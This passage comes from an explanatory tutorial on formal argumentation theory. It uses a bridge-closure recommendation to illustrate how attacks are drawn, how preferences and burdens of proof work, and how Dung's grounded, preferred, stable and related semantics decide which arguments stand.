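The arrows from D2 to D1 and from A2 to A1 already depend on judgements of this kind. "Technicians recalibrated gauge 4 yesterday" and "gauge 4 is faulty" attack each other unless there is a reason to prefer one. The single arrow from D2 to D1 is right if the recalibration came after the report of the fault. If somebody reported the fault this morning, D1 is more recent and D2's attack may fail.

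### Comparing the right parts

Preferences can give absurd results when the graph leaves out the structure of the arguments. Modgil and Prakken discuss an example from Amgoud and Vesic in which an expert says that a violin is a Stradivarius and therefore expensive, and a child says that it is not a Stradivarius. The graph has one arrow, from the child's argument to the expert's. The expert is more reliable, so the attack fails. Nothing defeats either argument, so both are accepted even though they contradict each other.

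Amgoud and Vesic proposed rejecting the attacker whenever a one-way attack fails this way. Modgil and Prakken reply that the graph is missing an argument, "The violin is a Stradivarius", which conflicts with what the child says and is stronger. Adding it defeats the child's argument without any new rule. This seems the better repair, because it also shows why the child's argument fails. Likewise, an owner who trusts the advising system cannot simply delete the arrow from D1 to R, because R and the claim that its gauge is faulty would then both be accepted.

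A related mistake is to compare whole arguments when the attack is on one step. Prakken gives a formal example in *Some reflections on two current trends in formal argumentation*, which can be adapted to the bridge. The first step of R is that the strain is above the limit, and the second is that the owner should therefore close the bridge. Suppose an engineer has better evidence that the strain is below the limit. Suppose also that arguments are ranked by their last step, as may suit legal rules, and that the rule about closing bridges is very strong. R then outranks the engineer's argument, so the attack on R fails. But the engineer's argument still defeats the smaller argument within R that the strain is above the limit. The accepted arguments in the graph then support both closing the bridge because of excessive strain and the conclusion that the strain is not excessive.

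ASPIC+ correctly compares the engineer's argument with the step it attacks, so R fails along with its faulty step. Prakken concludes that frameworks with preferences but no structure are abstract but not general, because they work only for some kinds of argument. He makes the same criticism of value-based frameworks.

### When the ranking depends on the audience

Some disagreements remain even when everyone accepts the facts. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon gives the example of two people arguing about income tax. One wants to raise it to promote equality, and the other opposes the increase in order to reward enterprise. Each may think the other's argument is sound, but they disagree about which value matters more.

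Bench-Capon's framework assigns a value to each argument. An ordering of the values from most to least important is called an audience, as *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) explains. The rule for defeat becomes:

A defeats B for an audience if and only if A attacks B and the audience does not rank B's value above A's

Suppose local shopkeepers argue against R because they would lose trade if the bridge were closed to lorries. R protects safety, so their attack fails for an audience that ranks safety above trade and succeeds for one with the opposite ranking. The objection that the only diversion runs past a school also appeals to safety. No ranking of values can settle its conflict with R, so the owner has to find out which danger is greater.

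Some verdicts are the same for every audience. Bench-Capon shows this with a well-known legal puzzle whose answer seems to depend on whether the audience ranks life above property. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic. The question is whether he must compensate her. One side argues that a person may use someone else's property to save their own life, and that nobody should die because they are too poor to pay. The other side appeals to Carla's property rights.

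But Hal has also put Carla's life at risk, because she may need the insulin. This objection is based on the value of life, so an audience that ranks life first cannot dismiss it. It defeats the claim that Hal may do anything to save himself, which was the only attack on the principle that nobody should save their own life by endangering another's. The principle now stands and defeats the plea of poverty, which was the only attack on the demand for compensation. An audience that ranks property first accepts the demand anyway. If Carla were a pharmacist who didn't need insulin herself, the objection would not apply, and whether the demand is accepted would again depend on the ranking. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it is accepted under every ranking, and subjectively acceptable if it is accepted under only some.

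An adviser can use this to see which disputes about values need settling. If R survives under every ranking that the people affected might hold, they don't have to agree on a ranking.

Values should not decide questions of fact. Bench-Capon treats factual arguments as free of values and lets them defeat any argument they attack. Bench-Capon and Atkinson similarly say in *Taxonomising Argument Types* that people may choose between actions according to their values but have less freedom in choosing what to believe. For example, an owner's preference for safety over trade has no bearing on whether gauge 4 is faulty.

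### Attacks that ignore preferences

P1 and A1 undercut R, so their attacks succeed however strong R is. Modgil and Prakken explain that an undercutter is a reason not to draw an inference, and letting the inference win because someone prefers its conclusion would contradict that reason. For example, if an object is under a red light, the fact that it looks very red doesn't support the conclusion that it is red.

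The undercutting argument can itself be wrong, and strength may matter in deciding whether it is. If someone denies that the light is on, the choice between the two reports can depend on which witness is more reliable.

Some attacks on premises also succeed regardless of preferences. Modgil and Prakken give the example of a premise assumed only because there is no evidence against it. Any acceptable evidence against the premise removes the reason for assuming it. The accuracy of gauge 4 is such a premise in R, so D1's attack succeeds too. Greater confidence in R therefore cannot block any of the three original objections.

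An undercutting argument can often replace a preference. For example, one can argue that being a penguin blocks the inference from being a bird to flying, instead of preferring "penguins don't fly" to "birds fly" because the first is more specific. This takes more writing, but it puts the reason for the preference on the graph, where people can object to it.

Modgil describes another way to do this, in which an argument for a preference attacks an arrow. Suppose Bob can take a last-minute holiday in Gstaad or in Cuba, and the arguments for the two trips attack each other. The argument that Bob prefers ski resorts because he likes skiing attacks the arrow from Cuba to Gstaad. Someone could object to this preference on the grounds that it hasn't snowed in Gstaad for a month. If the preference were only a number or a ranking, it would be hard to see where that objection belonged.

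### Who loses a tie

Sometimes nobody can find a reason to prefer one of P2 and P3 over the other. The graph then leaves R undecided, but the owner still has to close the bridge to lorries or leave it open. Courts often face this problem and solve it with burdens of proof.

In *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, Calegari and Sartor (2020) distinguish two burdens of proof. A party with the burden of production has to supply enough evidence to establish a claim if nobody argues against it. A party that does this can still fail to meet the burden of persuasion, which requires an argument that prevails over the arguments on the other side.

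The burden-of-persuasion model works in two stages. The first determines which arguments are accepted, rejected or undecided, without considering any burden. The second reconsiders only the undecided ones. If a party has the burden of persuasion for a claim and its argument for that claim is still undecided, the argument is rejected and cannot defeat any others. Doubt about an earlier step is enough, so a prosecutor whose case depends on a witness of doubtful reliability has not met the burden, even if nobody contradicts the final conclusion.

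In one example, a patient suffers harm during treatment. The doctor is not liable if she was not negligent, and she was not negligent if she followed the medical guidelines, but the evidence about whether she followed them is evenly balanced. Without a burden of persuasion, her liability is undecided. Italian law requires the doctor to show that she was not negligent, so she is found liable.

In another example, a woman shoots and kills a robber in her house. It remains unclear whether he was threatening her with a gun or running away. The prosecution has to show that she did not act in self-defence, so the court acquits her. The evidence is as balanced as in the doctor's case, but here the tie favours the defendant.

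The same method settles the tie between P2 and P3:

- If the adviser has to show that the clause waives the inspection, the model rejects P2. P1 then stands and R is rejected.
- If the objector has to show that the clause does not apply, the model rejects P3. P2 then defeats P1 and R is accepted.

The owner should assign the burden before anyone knows how it will resolve the tie. Otherwise it is too easy to choose the rule that gives the preferred answer. Calegari and Sartor point out that one can accept for legal purposes that the doctor was negligent and remain unsure whether she followed the guidelines. Similarly, if R is accepted because the objector failed to meet a burden, the result should be reported with a note that the meaning of the emergency clause is still in doubt.

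### Graphs drawn straight from prose

In the conversation about Tom's hike, these choices can change whether the proposal to go hiking is accepted. On the chain that the earlier researchers drew, it is rejected. To avoid this result, they added an attack from Dan's remark to Ben's and a new kind of arrow for support, and the proposal was then accepted.

Prakken and de Winter instead built the arguments from their premises and steps, and the proposal came out undecided. The same few sentences had now produced all three verdicts. Undecided is a better answer, because nothing in the conversation establishes whether the day will be rainy, sunny, or cloudy and dry.

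Their other example comes from Hunter's work on the probability of arguments. The first argument is that a patient's symptoms show a cold, and the second is that influenza is possible because it is very common at the moment. Hunter gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and draws a single arrow from the second to the first. The example is meant to show that a weaker argument can attack a stronger one without being attacked in return.

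Prakken and de Winter tried to write out the two arguments so that both the arrow and the numbers would be right. They could not do it:

- If the second argument undercuts the first, the single arrow is right. But Hunter defines the probability of an argument as the probability that all its premises are true. The premises here are that patients with these symptoms usually have a cold and that influenza is common, and both are certainly true.
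- If both arguments are deductive, their uncertainty has to come from "if" premises, such as "if a patient has these symptoms, the patient has a cold". But 0.9 is the chance of a cold given the symptoms, which is a different quantity from the probability that such a premise is true.
- If the conclusions are "this patient has a cold" and "this patient has influenza", and the patient cannot have both, the arguments attack each other. One could restore the single arrow by preferring the second argument, since its figure is for a more specific situation. But the same figure implies that 90% of such patients do not have influenza, and this gives a third argument that defeats the second.

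D1 would have a similar problem if the objector said gauge 4 "could be" faulty. That might mean the gauge is probably faulty, or only that nobody should rely on it before checking it.

Prakken and de Winter still call abstraction indispensable, because it lets researchers compare different systems of reasoning and prove results for large classes of them at once. They object to using it too early. In any real dispute the original arguments are available, so a graph drawn without examining them leaves out information people already have. One can build the arguments with all their structure, decide which arrows to draw, and only then reduce each argument to a point.

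Even careful readers may draw different graphs. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) compared its researchers' intended graphs for two dialogues with those participants drew, and some participants left out intended attacks. It is therefore worth having two people draw the arrows separately and discuss the differences.

### Checks for each arrow

1. If the target of an objection is unclear, ask the objector.
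2. Ask whether both arguments could be right. If they could, and neither blocks a step in the other, remove the arrow.
3. Find the exact premise, step or conclusion under attack. If it belongs to a smaller argument inside the target, compare strengths with that smaller argument.
4. Unless the attack is an undercutting one, look for an arrow in the other direction.
5. If a preference makes an attack fail, write down the reason for it. Do not use a preference to cancel an undercutting attack, or a ranking of values to settle a question of fact.
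6. If a conflict is still tied, keep both arrows and record who has the burden of persuasion.

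## Working out which arguments stand

Once someone has decided which arrows belong on the graph, the rest of the test is calculation. Three versions of the bridge graph show how the calculation works. The original has seven arguments, and the other two add P3, the lawyer's argument that the emergency clause covers only immediate danger. In the two-way version, P2 and P3 attack each other, while in the one-way version P3 attacks P2 but P2 doesn't attack P3.

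A semantics is a rule that determines which sets of arguments a person can accept together, and each set it allows is called an extension. The rules deal with sets because whether R stands depends on which replies stand with it.

### Conflict-free and admissible sets

A set is conflict-free if none of its arguments attacks another member or itself:

S is conflict-free if and only if there are no A, B ∈ S with (A, B) ∈ attacks

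{D1, P1, A1} is conflict-free, since all three objections could be right at once. {R, D1} is not.

This condition ignores attacks from outside the set, which is why Dung adds defence. A set defends an argument when it attacks every attacker of that argument:

S defends A if and only if, for every B that attacks A, some C ∈ S attacks B

{D2, P2, A2} defends R, but {D2, P2} doesn't because it leaves A1 unanswered. Every set defends D2, even the empty set ∅, because D2 has no attackers. Dung writes that A is "acceptable with respect to" S. *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, by Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, uses "defends", which is now common.

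A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. {D1, P1, A1} is not admissible, because it does not counterattack D2, P2 or A2. {R} is not admissible either, but {D2, P2, A2, R} is. In the original graph, this is the only admissible set that contains R.

An argument can defend itself. In the two-way version, {P2} is admissible because P2 attacks P3, its only attacker. {P3} is admissible for the same reason. {P2, P3} is not admissible, because P2 and P3 attack each other.

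### The characteristic function

The characteristic function F takes a set of arguments and returns everything that the set defends:

F(S) = {A ∈ AR : S defends A}

In the original graph, F({D2}) = {D2, P2, A2}. These three arguments have no attackers, so they appear in every output of F. Applying F again gives F({D2, P2, A2}) = {D2, P2, A2, R}.

This gives a shorter definition of an admissible set: S is admissible if it is conflict-free and S ⊆ F(S).

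F is monotonic, which means that if S ⊆ T, then F(S) ⊆ F(T). A larger set makes every attack that its subsets make, so it defends every argument they defend. It may also contain new conflicts, which F does not rule out. In the two-way version, for example, S = {D2, A2, P1, P2, P3, R} satisfies S = F(S) even though P2 and P3 attack each other, so the definitions below also require conflict-freeness.

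### The Fundamental Lemma

Dung's Fundamental Lemma concerns an admissible set S that defends two arguments, A and A′. It has two parts:

1. S ∪ {A} is admissible.
2. S ∪ {A} defends A′.

To prove the first part, suppose that S ∪ {A} contains a conflict. Since S is conflict-free, either some member of S attacks A, or A attacks itself or a member of S. In the second case, S defends whatever A attacks, so some member of S must attack A. Both cases therefore give a C in S that attacks A. But S defends A, so some member of S attacks C, which contradicts S being conflict-free. Hence S ∪ {A} is conflict-free. It is also admissible, because S already defended A and all its own members, and adding A removes no attacks. For the second part, S already defended A′, so S ∪ {A} does too.

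The lemma means that one can accept defended arguments one at a time, in any order, without later withdrawing any. It applies only if the set accepted so far defends both arguments being added. {D2, A2} is admissible in the two-way version, but it defends neither P2 nor P3, so the lemma does not show that both can be added.

In *A Formalisation of Abstract Argumentation in Higher-Order Logic*, Steen and Fuenmayor (2021) checked the lemma with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a proof. They also verified that F is monotonic.

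### Complete, grounded, preferred and stable extensions

Dung defines four kinds of extension. In the table, S⁺ is the set of arguments that S attacks, and AR \ S is the set of arguments outside S.

| Extension | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | a conflict-free set that contains exactly the arguments it defends | S is conflict-free and S = F(S) |
| Grounded | the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends | the least S with S = F(S) |
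| Preferred | an admissible set that nobody can enlarge without losing admissibility | S is admissible, and no admissible T has S ⊂ T |
| Stable | a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it | S is conflict-free and S⁺ = AR \ S |

Dung compares a complete extension to the view of a confident person who believes everything he can defend. The grounded extension is the most cautious of these views, and the preferred extensions accept as much as possible. A stable extension leaves no argument undecided.

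The "smallest" or "least" set of a kind is the one contained in all the others of that kind. One graph can have preferred extensions of different sizes, so a preferred extension does not need to have the most members.

Several results connect the four kinds.

**A preferred extension always exists.** The empty set is admissible in every framework. Starting from it, we can keep moving to a larger admissible set that contains the current one. In a finite graph this must stop, and the final set is a preferred extension. For infinite graphs, Caminada points out that the union of an ever-growing sequence of admissible sets is itself admissible, so Zorn's lemma guarantees an admissible set that no larger one contains. The argument works from any admissible starting set, so every admissible set lies inside some preferred extension. To show that R belongs to a preferred extension, it is therefore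 enough to find one admissible set that contains R.

**Every preferred extension is complete.** If a preferred extension defended an argument outside it, then by the Fundamental Lemma, adding that argument would produce a larger admissible set. This is impossible because a preferred extension is a maximal admissible set.

**Every stable extension is preferred.** A stable extension S is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it. Any attacker of S must therefore lie outside S, and S attacks it back. So S defends all its members and is admissible. No larger set is admissible, because it would contain an argument that S attacks.

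A preferred extension is not always stable. Dung's counterexample is a framework whose only argument attacks itself. The empty set is the only admissible set, so it is the preferred extension. It is not stable because it doesn't attack the argument outside it.

**The grounded extension is the least complete extension.** For a finite graph, we can build it by starting with ∅ and applying F repeatedly. Each application adds only arguments that the current set defends, so the set stays admissible by the Fundamental Lemma. It eventually stops growing at a set G with G = F(G), so G is complete. Any complete extension E contains ∅, and F is monotonic, so F(∅) ⊆ F(E) = E. Applying F again gives F(F(∅)) ⊆ E, and so on until G ⊆ E. G is therefore a subset of every complete extension, including every preferred and stable one.

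This last proof also shows how to calculate the grounded extension.

### Calculating the three versions of the bridge graph

In the original graph, the three replies enter first, and then R enters. D1, P1 and A1 never enter, because nothing attacks the replies to them.

F(∅) = {D2, P2, A2}

F(F(∅)) = {D2, P2, A2, R}

F(F(F(∅))) = {D2, P2, A2, R}

The third application adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {D2, P2, A2, R} and R is accepted.

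Dung proved that the grounded extension is also the only complete, preferred and stable extension when the graph has no endless chain of attackers, in which a second argument attacks the first, a third attacks the second, and so on forever. In a finite graph, only a cycle can produce such a chain. If a finite graph has no cycles, the choice among these semantics cannot change the verdict, so it is worth checking for cycles before debating which semantics to use.

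The one-way version has no cycle either. P3 has no attackers and enters first in place of P2. By attacking P2, P3 defends P1:

F(∅) = {D2, A2, P3}

F(F(∅)) = {D2, A2, P3, P1}

A further application changes nothing. P1 is in the extension and attacks R, so R is rejected.

The two-way version stops after one step:

F(∅) = {D2, A2}

F({D2, A2}) = {D2, A2}

The set {D2, A2} attacks neither P2 nor P3, so it defends neither of them. It also doesn't defend P1 against P2, or R against P1. The grounded extension is therefore {D2, A2}, and R is undecided because the extension neither contains nor attacks it.

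The other complete extensions come from accepting either P2 or P3. The set {D2, A2, P2} is admissible and defends R, which gives {D2, A2, P2, R}. The set {D2, A2, P3} is also admissible and defends P1, which gives {D2, A2, P3, P1}. Neither extension is contained in a larger admissible set, so both are preferred. Both are also stable, because each attacks all four arguments outside it.

The following table shows how many sets pass each condition.

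| | Original | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sets of arguments | 128 | 256 | 256 |
| Conflict-free sets | 35 | 57 | 57 |
| Admissible sets | 9 | 12 | 17 |
| Complete extensions | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Preferred extensions | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Stable extensions | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The one-way and two-way versions have the same number of conflict-free sets because two arguments conflict whichever one attacks the other. The direction of an attack does affect which sets can defend themselves.

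### When the standards agree

The preferred extensions of the two-way version are both stable because the dispute has two sides and every attack is between them. R, D2, P2 and A2 support closing the bridge to lorries, while D1, P1, A1 and P3 oppose the closure. Zhang and Liu (2026) prove in *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* that all preferred extensions are stable in any graph with this structure, called a bipartite graph.

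They show that, for finite graphs, having no cycle with an odd number of attacks is enough. Their condition also allows odd cycles that contain at least two mutual attacks. Suppose three engineers propose different strain limits and each rejects the other two proposals. The three arguments form an odd cycle, but every attack is mutual, so accepting any one argument rules out the other two.

In a graph with two sides, the grounded extension contains exactly the arguments that all the preferred extensions share. In the two-way version these are D2 and A2. Dung proved that this holds for any framework without controversial arguments. An argument is controversial if it both indirectly attacks and indirectly defends the same argument, which means that one chain of attacks between them has an odd number of steps and another has an even number. In a two-sided graph, an odd chain always ends on the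 opposite side and an even chain on the same side, so no argument can be controversial.

### Finding the verdicts on paper

Labels give the same results as sets and are easier to use with a pencil. Each argument is accepted, rejected or undecided, according to two rules:

- An argument is accepted if and only if all its attackers are rejected.
- An argument is rejected if and only if at least one of its attackers is accepted.

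Any argument that meets neither condition is undecided. Caminada calls a set of labels that follows these rules a complete labelling. Each complete labelling corresponds to exactly one complete extension E. The arguments in E are accepted, those in E⁺ are rejected, and the rest are undecided.

The following steps find the grounded labelling:

1. Write "accepted" next to every unlabelled argument whose attackers are all rejected. On the first pass, these are the arguments without attackers.
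2. Write "rejected" next to every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until neither adds a label.
4. Write "undecided" next to the remaining arguments.

On the bridge graph, they give:

| Version | First pass | Second pass | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | accept D2, P2, A2; reject D1, P1, A1 | accept R | none |
| One-way | accept D2, A2, P3; reject D1, A1, P2 | accept P1; reject R | none |
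| Two-way | accept D2, A2; reject D1, A1 | no change | P1, P2, P3, R |

*Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation* (2024) sets out the same procedure in worked solutions for language models and notes that it mirrors repeated applications of F.

"Undecided" is not available for every argument someone feels unsure about. D2 has no attackers, so the first rule requires its acceptance.

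If any arguments are undecided, a few more steps find the preferred labellings:

5. Erase the "undecided" labels. Choose one of these arguments and suppose that it is accepted. Reject everything that attacks it and everything it attacks.
6. Check that each rejected argument has an accepted attacker. If one doesn't, accept one of its attackers and treat that argument as in step 5. If an argument would need two different labels, this attempt has failed.
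7. Repeat steps 1 to 3, then try to accept another unlabelled argument in the same way. When no such attempt works, mark the remaining arguments undecided.
8. Go back and try every other choice.

In the two-way version, accepting P2 means rejecting P1 and P3. All of R's attackers are then rejected, so R is accepted. Accepting P3 instead means rejecting P2, which leads to accepting P1 and rejecting R. Starting from R or P1 gives the same two results. Both are preferred labellings with no undecided arguments, so they are also stable.

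Rejecting the attackers in step 5 is easy to forget. Steen and Fuenmayor examined a version of the Fundamental Lemma for labels with this mistake, under which one can label an argument "accepted" if the accepted arguments defend it, and leave all other labels unchanged. A program that searches for counterexamples refuted it in under a second. In the counterexample, A attacks B and B attacks C, with A accepted and the other two undecided. A defends C, but accepting C while B is still undecided breaks the first rule. The corrected lemma also rejects the attackers of the newly accepted argument.

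Sometimes no argument can be accepted. In an example of Caminada's, Bert says that Ernie is unreliable, Ernie says that Elmo is unreliable, and Elmo says that Bert is unreliable. Accepting Bert's statement means rejecting both Ernie's and Elmo's, but Elmo's can be rejected only if Ernie's is accepted. Starting with Ernie's or Elmo's statement leads to the same problem, so all three statements are undecided and the graph has no stable extension.

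Baroni and colleagues give a larger graph in which one preferred extension is stable and another is not. In terms of Caminada's example, suppose X attacks Bert's statement, and X and another argument, Y, attack each other. Accepting X means rejecting Y and Bert's statement, accepting Ernie's and rejecting Elmo's. This preferred extension, X with Ernie's statement, is stable because every argument is either accepted or rejected. Accepting Y means rejecting X, which leaves the three original statements undecided, so the preferred extension containing only Y is not stable.

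### Finding circular defences

Accepted arguments can have very different defences. In the original graph, R's defence ends in replies that no argument attacks. In one preferred extension of the two-way version, R depends on P2, and only P2 itself defends P2 against P3.

Baroni and colleagues describe a way to number the labels that exposes this difference:

- An accepted argument without attackers gets 1.
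- A rejected argument gets one more than the lowest number among its accepted attackers.
- Any other accepted argument gets one more than the highest number among its attackers.

In the original graph, the replies get 1, the objections get 2 and R gets 3. In the two-way version with P2 accepted, P3's number must be one more than P2's, and P2's must be one more than P3's. No finite numbers satisfy both conditions, so P2 and P3 get ∞. P1, whose only accepted attacker is P2, also gets ∞, and so does R.

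An admissible set is strongly admissible if it allows a labelling with only finite numbers. The grounded extension is the largest such set. Anyone who accepts R in the two-way version therefore accepts an argument outside the grounded extension and relies on a circular defence.

### Sceptical and credulous acceptance

When a graph has several extensions, there are two obvious ways to turn them into one answer about R. An argument is sceptically accepted if it belongs to every extension, and credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one:

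A is sceptically accepted if and only if A ∈ E for every extension E

A is credulously accepted if and only if A ∈ E for some extension E

Both depend on the semantics. Using preferred extensions, the results for R are:

| Version | Sceptically accepted? | Credulously accepted? | Verdict in the grounded labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | accepted |
| Two-way | no | yes | undecided |
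| One-way | no | no | rejected |

Stable extensions give the same answers for these graphs. Grounded semantics gives only one extension, so sceptical and credulous acceptance are the same, and R passes only in the original graph.

If a graph has no stable extension, every argument trivially belongs to all of them. Baroni and colleagues avoid this by applying the two terms only when at least one extension exists.

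Credulously accepted arguments may conflict. In the two-way version, R and P1 are both credulously accepted, although P1 attacks R. So "R is credulously accepted" means that someone could consistently defend R, though someone might also be able to consistently defend an objection to it.

Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics can also include arguments that the grounded extension leaves out. Suppose that P3 is not on the graph and the adviser replies to P1 with P4 and P5 instead of P2. P4 is that the old edition of the code is in force and requires only one inspection. P5 is that the new edition is in force and waives the second inspection for bridges with high strain. Each attacks P1, and they attack each other because only one edition can be in force. The preferred extensions are {D2, A2, P4, R} and {D2, A2, P5, R}. R belongs to both, so it is sceptically accepted. But the grounded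 extension is only {D2, A2}, because neither P4 nor P5 can be added until the other is defeated, which leaves R undefended.

P4 and P5 both support R but attack each other, so this graph doesn't have two clear sides. The arguments shared by all the preferred extensions, {D2, A2, R}, are not an admissible set because they include no answer to P1, although each extension has one. An adviser could truthfully say that R survives whichever edition applies, but couldn't yet say which reply is right.

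A more detailed answer lists all the labels that an argument receives across the complete labellings. Baroni and colleagues distinguish six results:

| Labels across the complete labellings | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| accepted only | strong accept | R in the original graph |
| accepted, undecided | weak accept | R with P4 and P5 |
| accepted, rejected, undecided | undetermined borderline | R in the two-way version |
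| undecided only | determined borderline | Bert's statement about Ernie |
| rejected, undecided | weak reject | P1 with P4 and P5 |
| rejected only | strong reject | R in the one-way version |

If an argument is accepted in one complete labelling and rejected in another, it is undecided in the grounded labelling, which is also complete.

### Testing R in a discussion

Caminada describes two discussion games that test one argument without labelling the whole graph. In each, a proponent opens with that argument, then an opponent and the proponent take turns attacking each other's arguments, and whoever makes the last move wins.

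In the game for credulous acceptance under preferred semantics, the opponent may attack any argument the proponent has made but may not repeat a move. The proponent must answer the opponent's latest argument. The proponent may repeat its own arguments but may not use one that the opponent has used.

In the two-way version, the proponent opens with R and answers P1 with P2. When the opponent attacks P2 with P3, the proponent repeats P2, which also attacks P3. The opponent then tries D1 and A1, and the proponent answers with D2 and A2. The opponent has no moves left, so R is credulously accepted. The arguments the proponent used, {R, P2, D2, A2}, form an admissible set.

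In the game for the grounded extension, the proponent can no longer repeat a move. The opponent may repeat moves but can attack only the proponent's latest argument. The discussion again goes from R to P1, P2 and P3, but now the opponent wins because the proponent has no other answer to P3.

In this second game, the proponent must have a reply to every choice the opponent could make to show that R is in the grounded extension, because a single win might only mean that the opponent chose a weak line of attack. In the original graph, the opponent can start with D1, P1 or A1, and the proponent ends the discussion by replying with D2, P2 or A2 respectively.

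## Choosing how strict the test should be

In the two-way version of the bridge graph, where P2 and P3 attack each other, R's proponent loses the discussion game for the grounded extension but wins the one for credulous acceptance under preferred semantics. Both results are correct because the games apply different standards, and the owner has to decide which standard R must meet.

The owner can work out the grounded labelling first and consider other standards only if it leaves R undecided. Every preferred or stable extension contains the grounded extension, so neither standard can overturn the grounded labelling's verdict if R is accepted or rejected.

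### Standoffs

In the two-way version, grounded semantics leaves R undecided, which Baroni and colleagues call an explicit abstention from decision. Both R and P1 pass the test under credulous acceptance.

The owner learns from the grounded result that somebody needs to find out what the emergency clause means. The credulous result is less helpful, because opposite recommendations can both pass that test. It is more useful for ruling advice out, since a recommendation that belongs to no preferred extension, such as R in the one-way version, has no consistent defence.

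Abstaining has consequences too. While R is undecided, lorries keep crossing the bridge, so in practice the owner has chosen to leave it open.

Credulous acceptance also lets an adviser make recommendations that cannot be accepted together. Suppose the adviser uses P2 to defend this closure and then uses P3 to oppose closing another bridge. Each recommendation belongs to some preferred extension, but no extension contains both. The owner should ask for one extension that contains everything the adviser recommends.

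### Contradictory experts who both refute the objection

Now suppose D2 is not on the graph. The objector says that gauge 4 is faulty because it gave odd readings last month, and two engineers have investigated. Their reports replace D2:

- D3: The odd readings came from a loose cable, which technicians have since repaired, so the gauge is sound.
- D4: The cable was never loose. The odd readings came from the recording software, which technicians have since corrected, so the gauge is sound.

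The two reports attack each other, and both attack D1. P2 and A2 still defeat the objections about procedure and authority, so D1 is the only objection left. The preferred extensions are {D3, P2, A2, R} and {D4, P2, A2, R}, both of which contain R. The grounded extension is {P2, A2}, so R is undecided.

The case for accepting R is that the engineers' disagreement makes no difference to it. On either account, the gauge is sound and the bridge should close to lorries. D1 has no consistent defence, because accepting it means rejecting both reports, D3 and D4, and the only argument against each report is the other one. Waiting for the engineers to agree on the cause would delay the closure over a detail.

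The case against is that both engineers could be wrong. Water may have got into the gauge itself, for example. Their disagreement makes a double mistake more likely, because it rules out the possibility that both are right. If each engineer is right with probability p, their mistakes are independent, and two wrong reports never agree, then the probability that both are wrong, given that they disagree, is:

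(1 − p)² / (1 − p²) = (1 − p) / (1 + p)

If two engineers who are each right 90% of the time disagree, the chance that both are wrong is about 5%, compared with 1% before anyone knew that they disagreed. If each is right 60% of the time, the chance is 25%. A 5% risk may be tolerable for a temporary closure but not for an irreversible decision.

The philosopher John Horty raised a similar doubt about conclusions that rest on conflicting evidence. *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* quotes him as saying that most people he showed an example to were suspicious of the conclusion, though he had not done a formal survey. But Prakken, in *On Validating Theories of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, warns that such intuitions are hard to interpret, because people may think the pattern of reasoning is invalid or may be assuming extra information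 that defeats this instance of it.

If the owner is suspicious because of extra information, that information belongs on the graph. Someone could argue that at least one engineer has badly misjudged this gauge and nobody knows which, so neither report is good evidence. This argument undercuts D3 and D4. If nothing defeats it, D1 stands and R is rejected under every standard. The owner then has something specific to investigate, the engineers' reliability.

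Two checks help to decide whether R should pass:

- **Do the reports cover every possibility?** P4 and P5 covered both editions of the code, so it was safe to accept R without knowing which edition was in force. D3 and D4 leave out other possible causes.
- **Do the reports share a finding that does not depend on the disputed part?** If both engineers tested gauge 4 against a reference gauge and got matching readings, that result should be a separate argument. The dispute about the cable doesn't affect it, so it defeats D1 even under grounded semantics.

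If the answer to both is no, I would be misleading the owner to call D1 refuted.

### An unrelated quarrel

In the original bridge graph, R passes every standard. We can add to this graph statements by three painting contractors that don't concern lorries or gauges. The first contractor says that the second keeps unreliable records, the second says the same of the third, and the third says the same of the first.

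The grounded extension and the only preferred extension are both still {D2, P2, A2, R}. But the framework no longer has a stable extension, because the contractors form the same kind of cycle as Bert, Ernie and Elmo. Under stable semantics, R therefore passes the sceptical test trivially and fails the credulous one, although the sceptical test is supposed to be stricter.

D1 also passes the sceptical test vacuously, because there is no stable extension that could exclude it. For this reason, Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, left stable semantics out of their comparison with human judgements. Someone who reports that advice belongs to every stable extension should first show that at least one exists.

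### Self-attacking arguments

An argument attacks itself when accepting it would be a reason to reject it. Suppose the lawyer replaces P3 with P6, the argument that only the body that wrote the code may interpret its clauses, and that this clause covers only immediate danger. The lawyer does not belong to that body, so P6 disqualifies the lawyer's own interpretation as well as the adviser's, and therefore attacks both itself and P2.

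No conflict-free set can contain P6, but P6 can still block the recommendation, R. If P2 attacks P6 in return, the only preferred extension is {D2, A2, P2, R}, which is also stable, but R is still undecided under grounded semantics because P2 has no defender except itself. If P2 does not attack P6, then P2 and R are undecided under preferred semantics too, and there is no stable extension.

P6 should be split into two points rather than deleted, because it attacks itself only by combining a serious objection with a bad one. The serious objection, that only the code's authors may interpret it, does not attack itself. It attacks both the lawyer's reading and P2. If nothing defeats it, P2 is defeated, P1 stands and R is rejected.

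### Semi-stable, ideal and CF2 semantics

Researchers have proposed many other semantics, often in response to cases like these. Three of them come up often.

**Semi-stable semantics** deals with graphs that have no stable extension. An admissible set is a semi-stable extension if no other admissible set contains or attacks all the same arguments and more. Every finite graph has at least one semi-stable extension, and if a graph has stable extensions, those are its only semi-stable ones. In the graph with the quarrelling contractors, the semi-stable extension is {D2, P2, A2, R}, so their quarrel no longer affects R.

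Settling as many arguments as possible can favor one side of a standoff just because it attacks a self-attacking argument, an odd side effect that stable semantics shares. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* includes a small graph in which two arguments attack each other, and one of them also attacks a third argument that attacks itself. Each of the first two belongs to a preferred extension, but only the one that attacks the third belongs to a stable extension.

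The same thing could happen to R. If P3 in the two-way version also attacked a self-attacking remark, the only stable and semi-stable extension would contain P3 and P1, and R would be rejected even though nobody had learned anything new about the emergency clause. An objector who understood this could break the tie in P3's favor by adding such a remark for P3 to attack.

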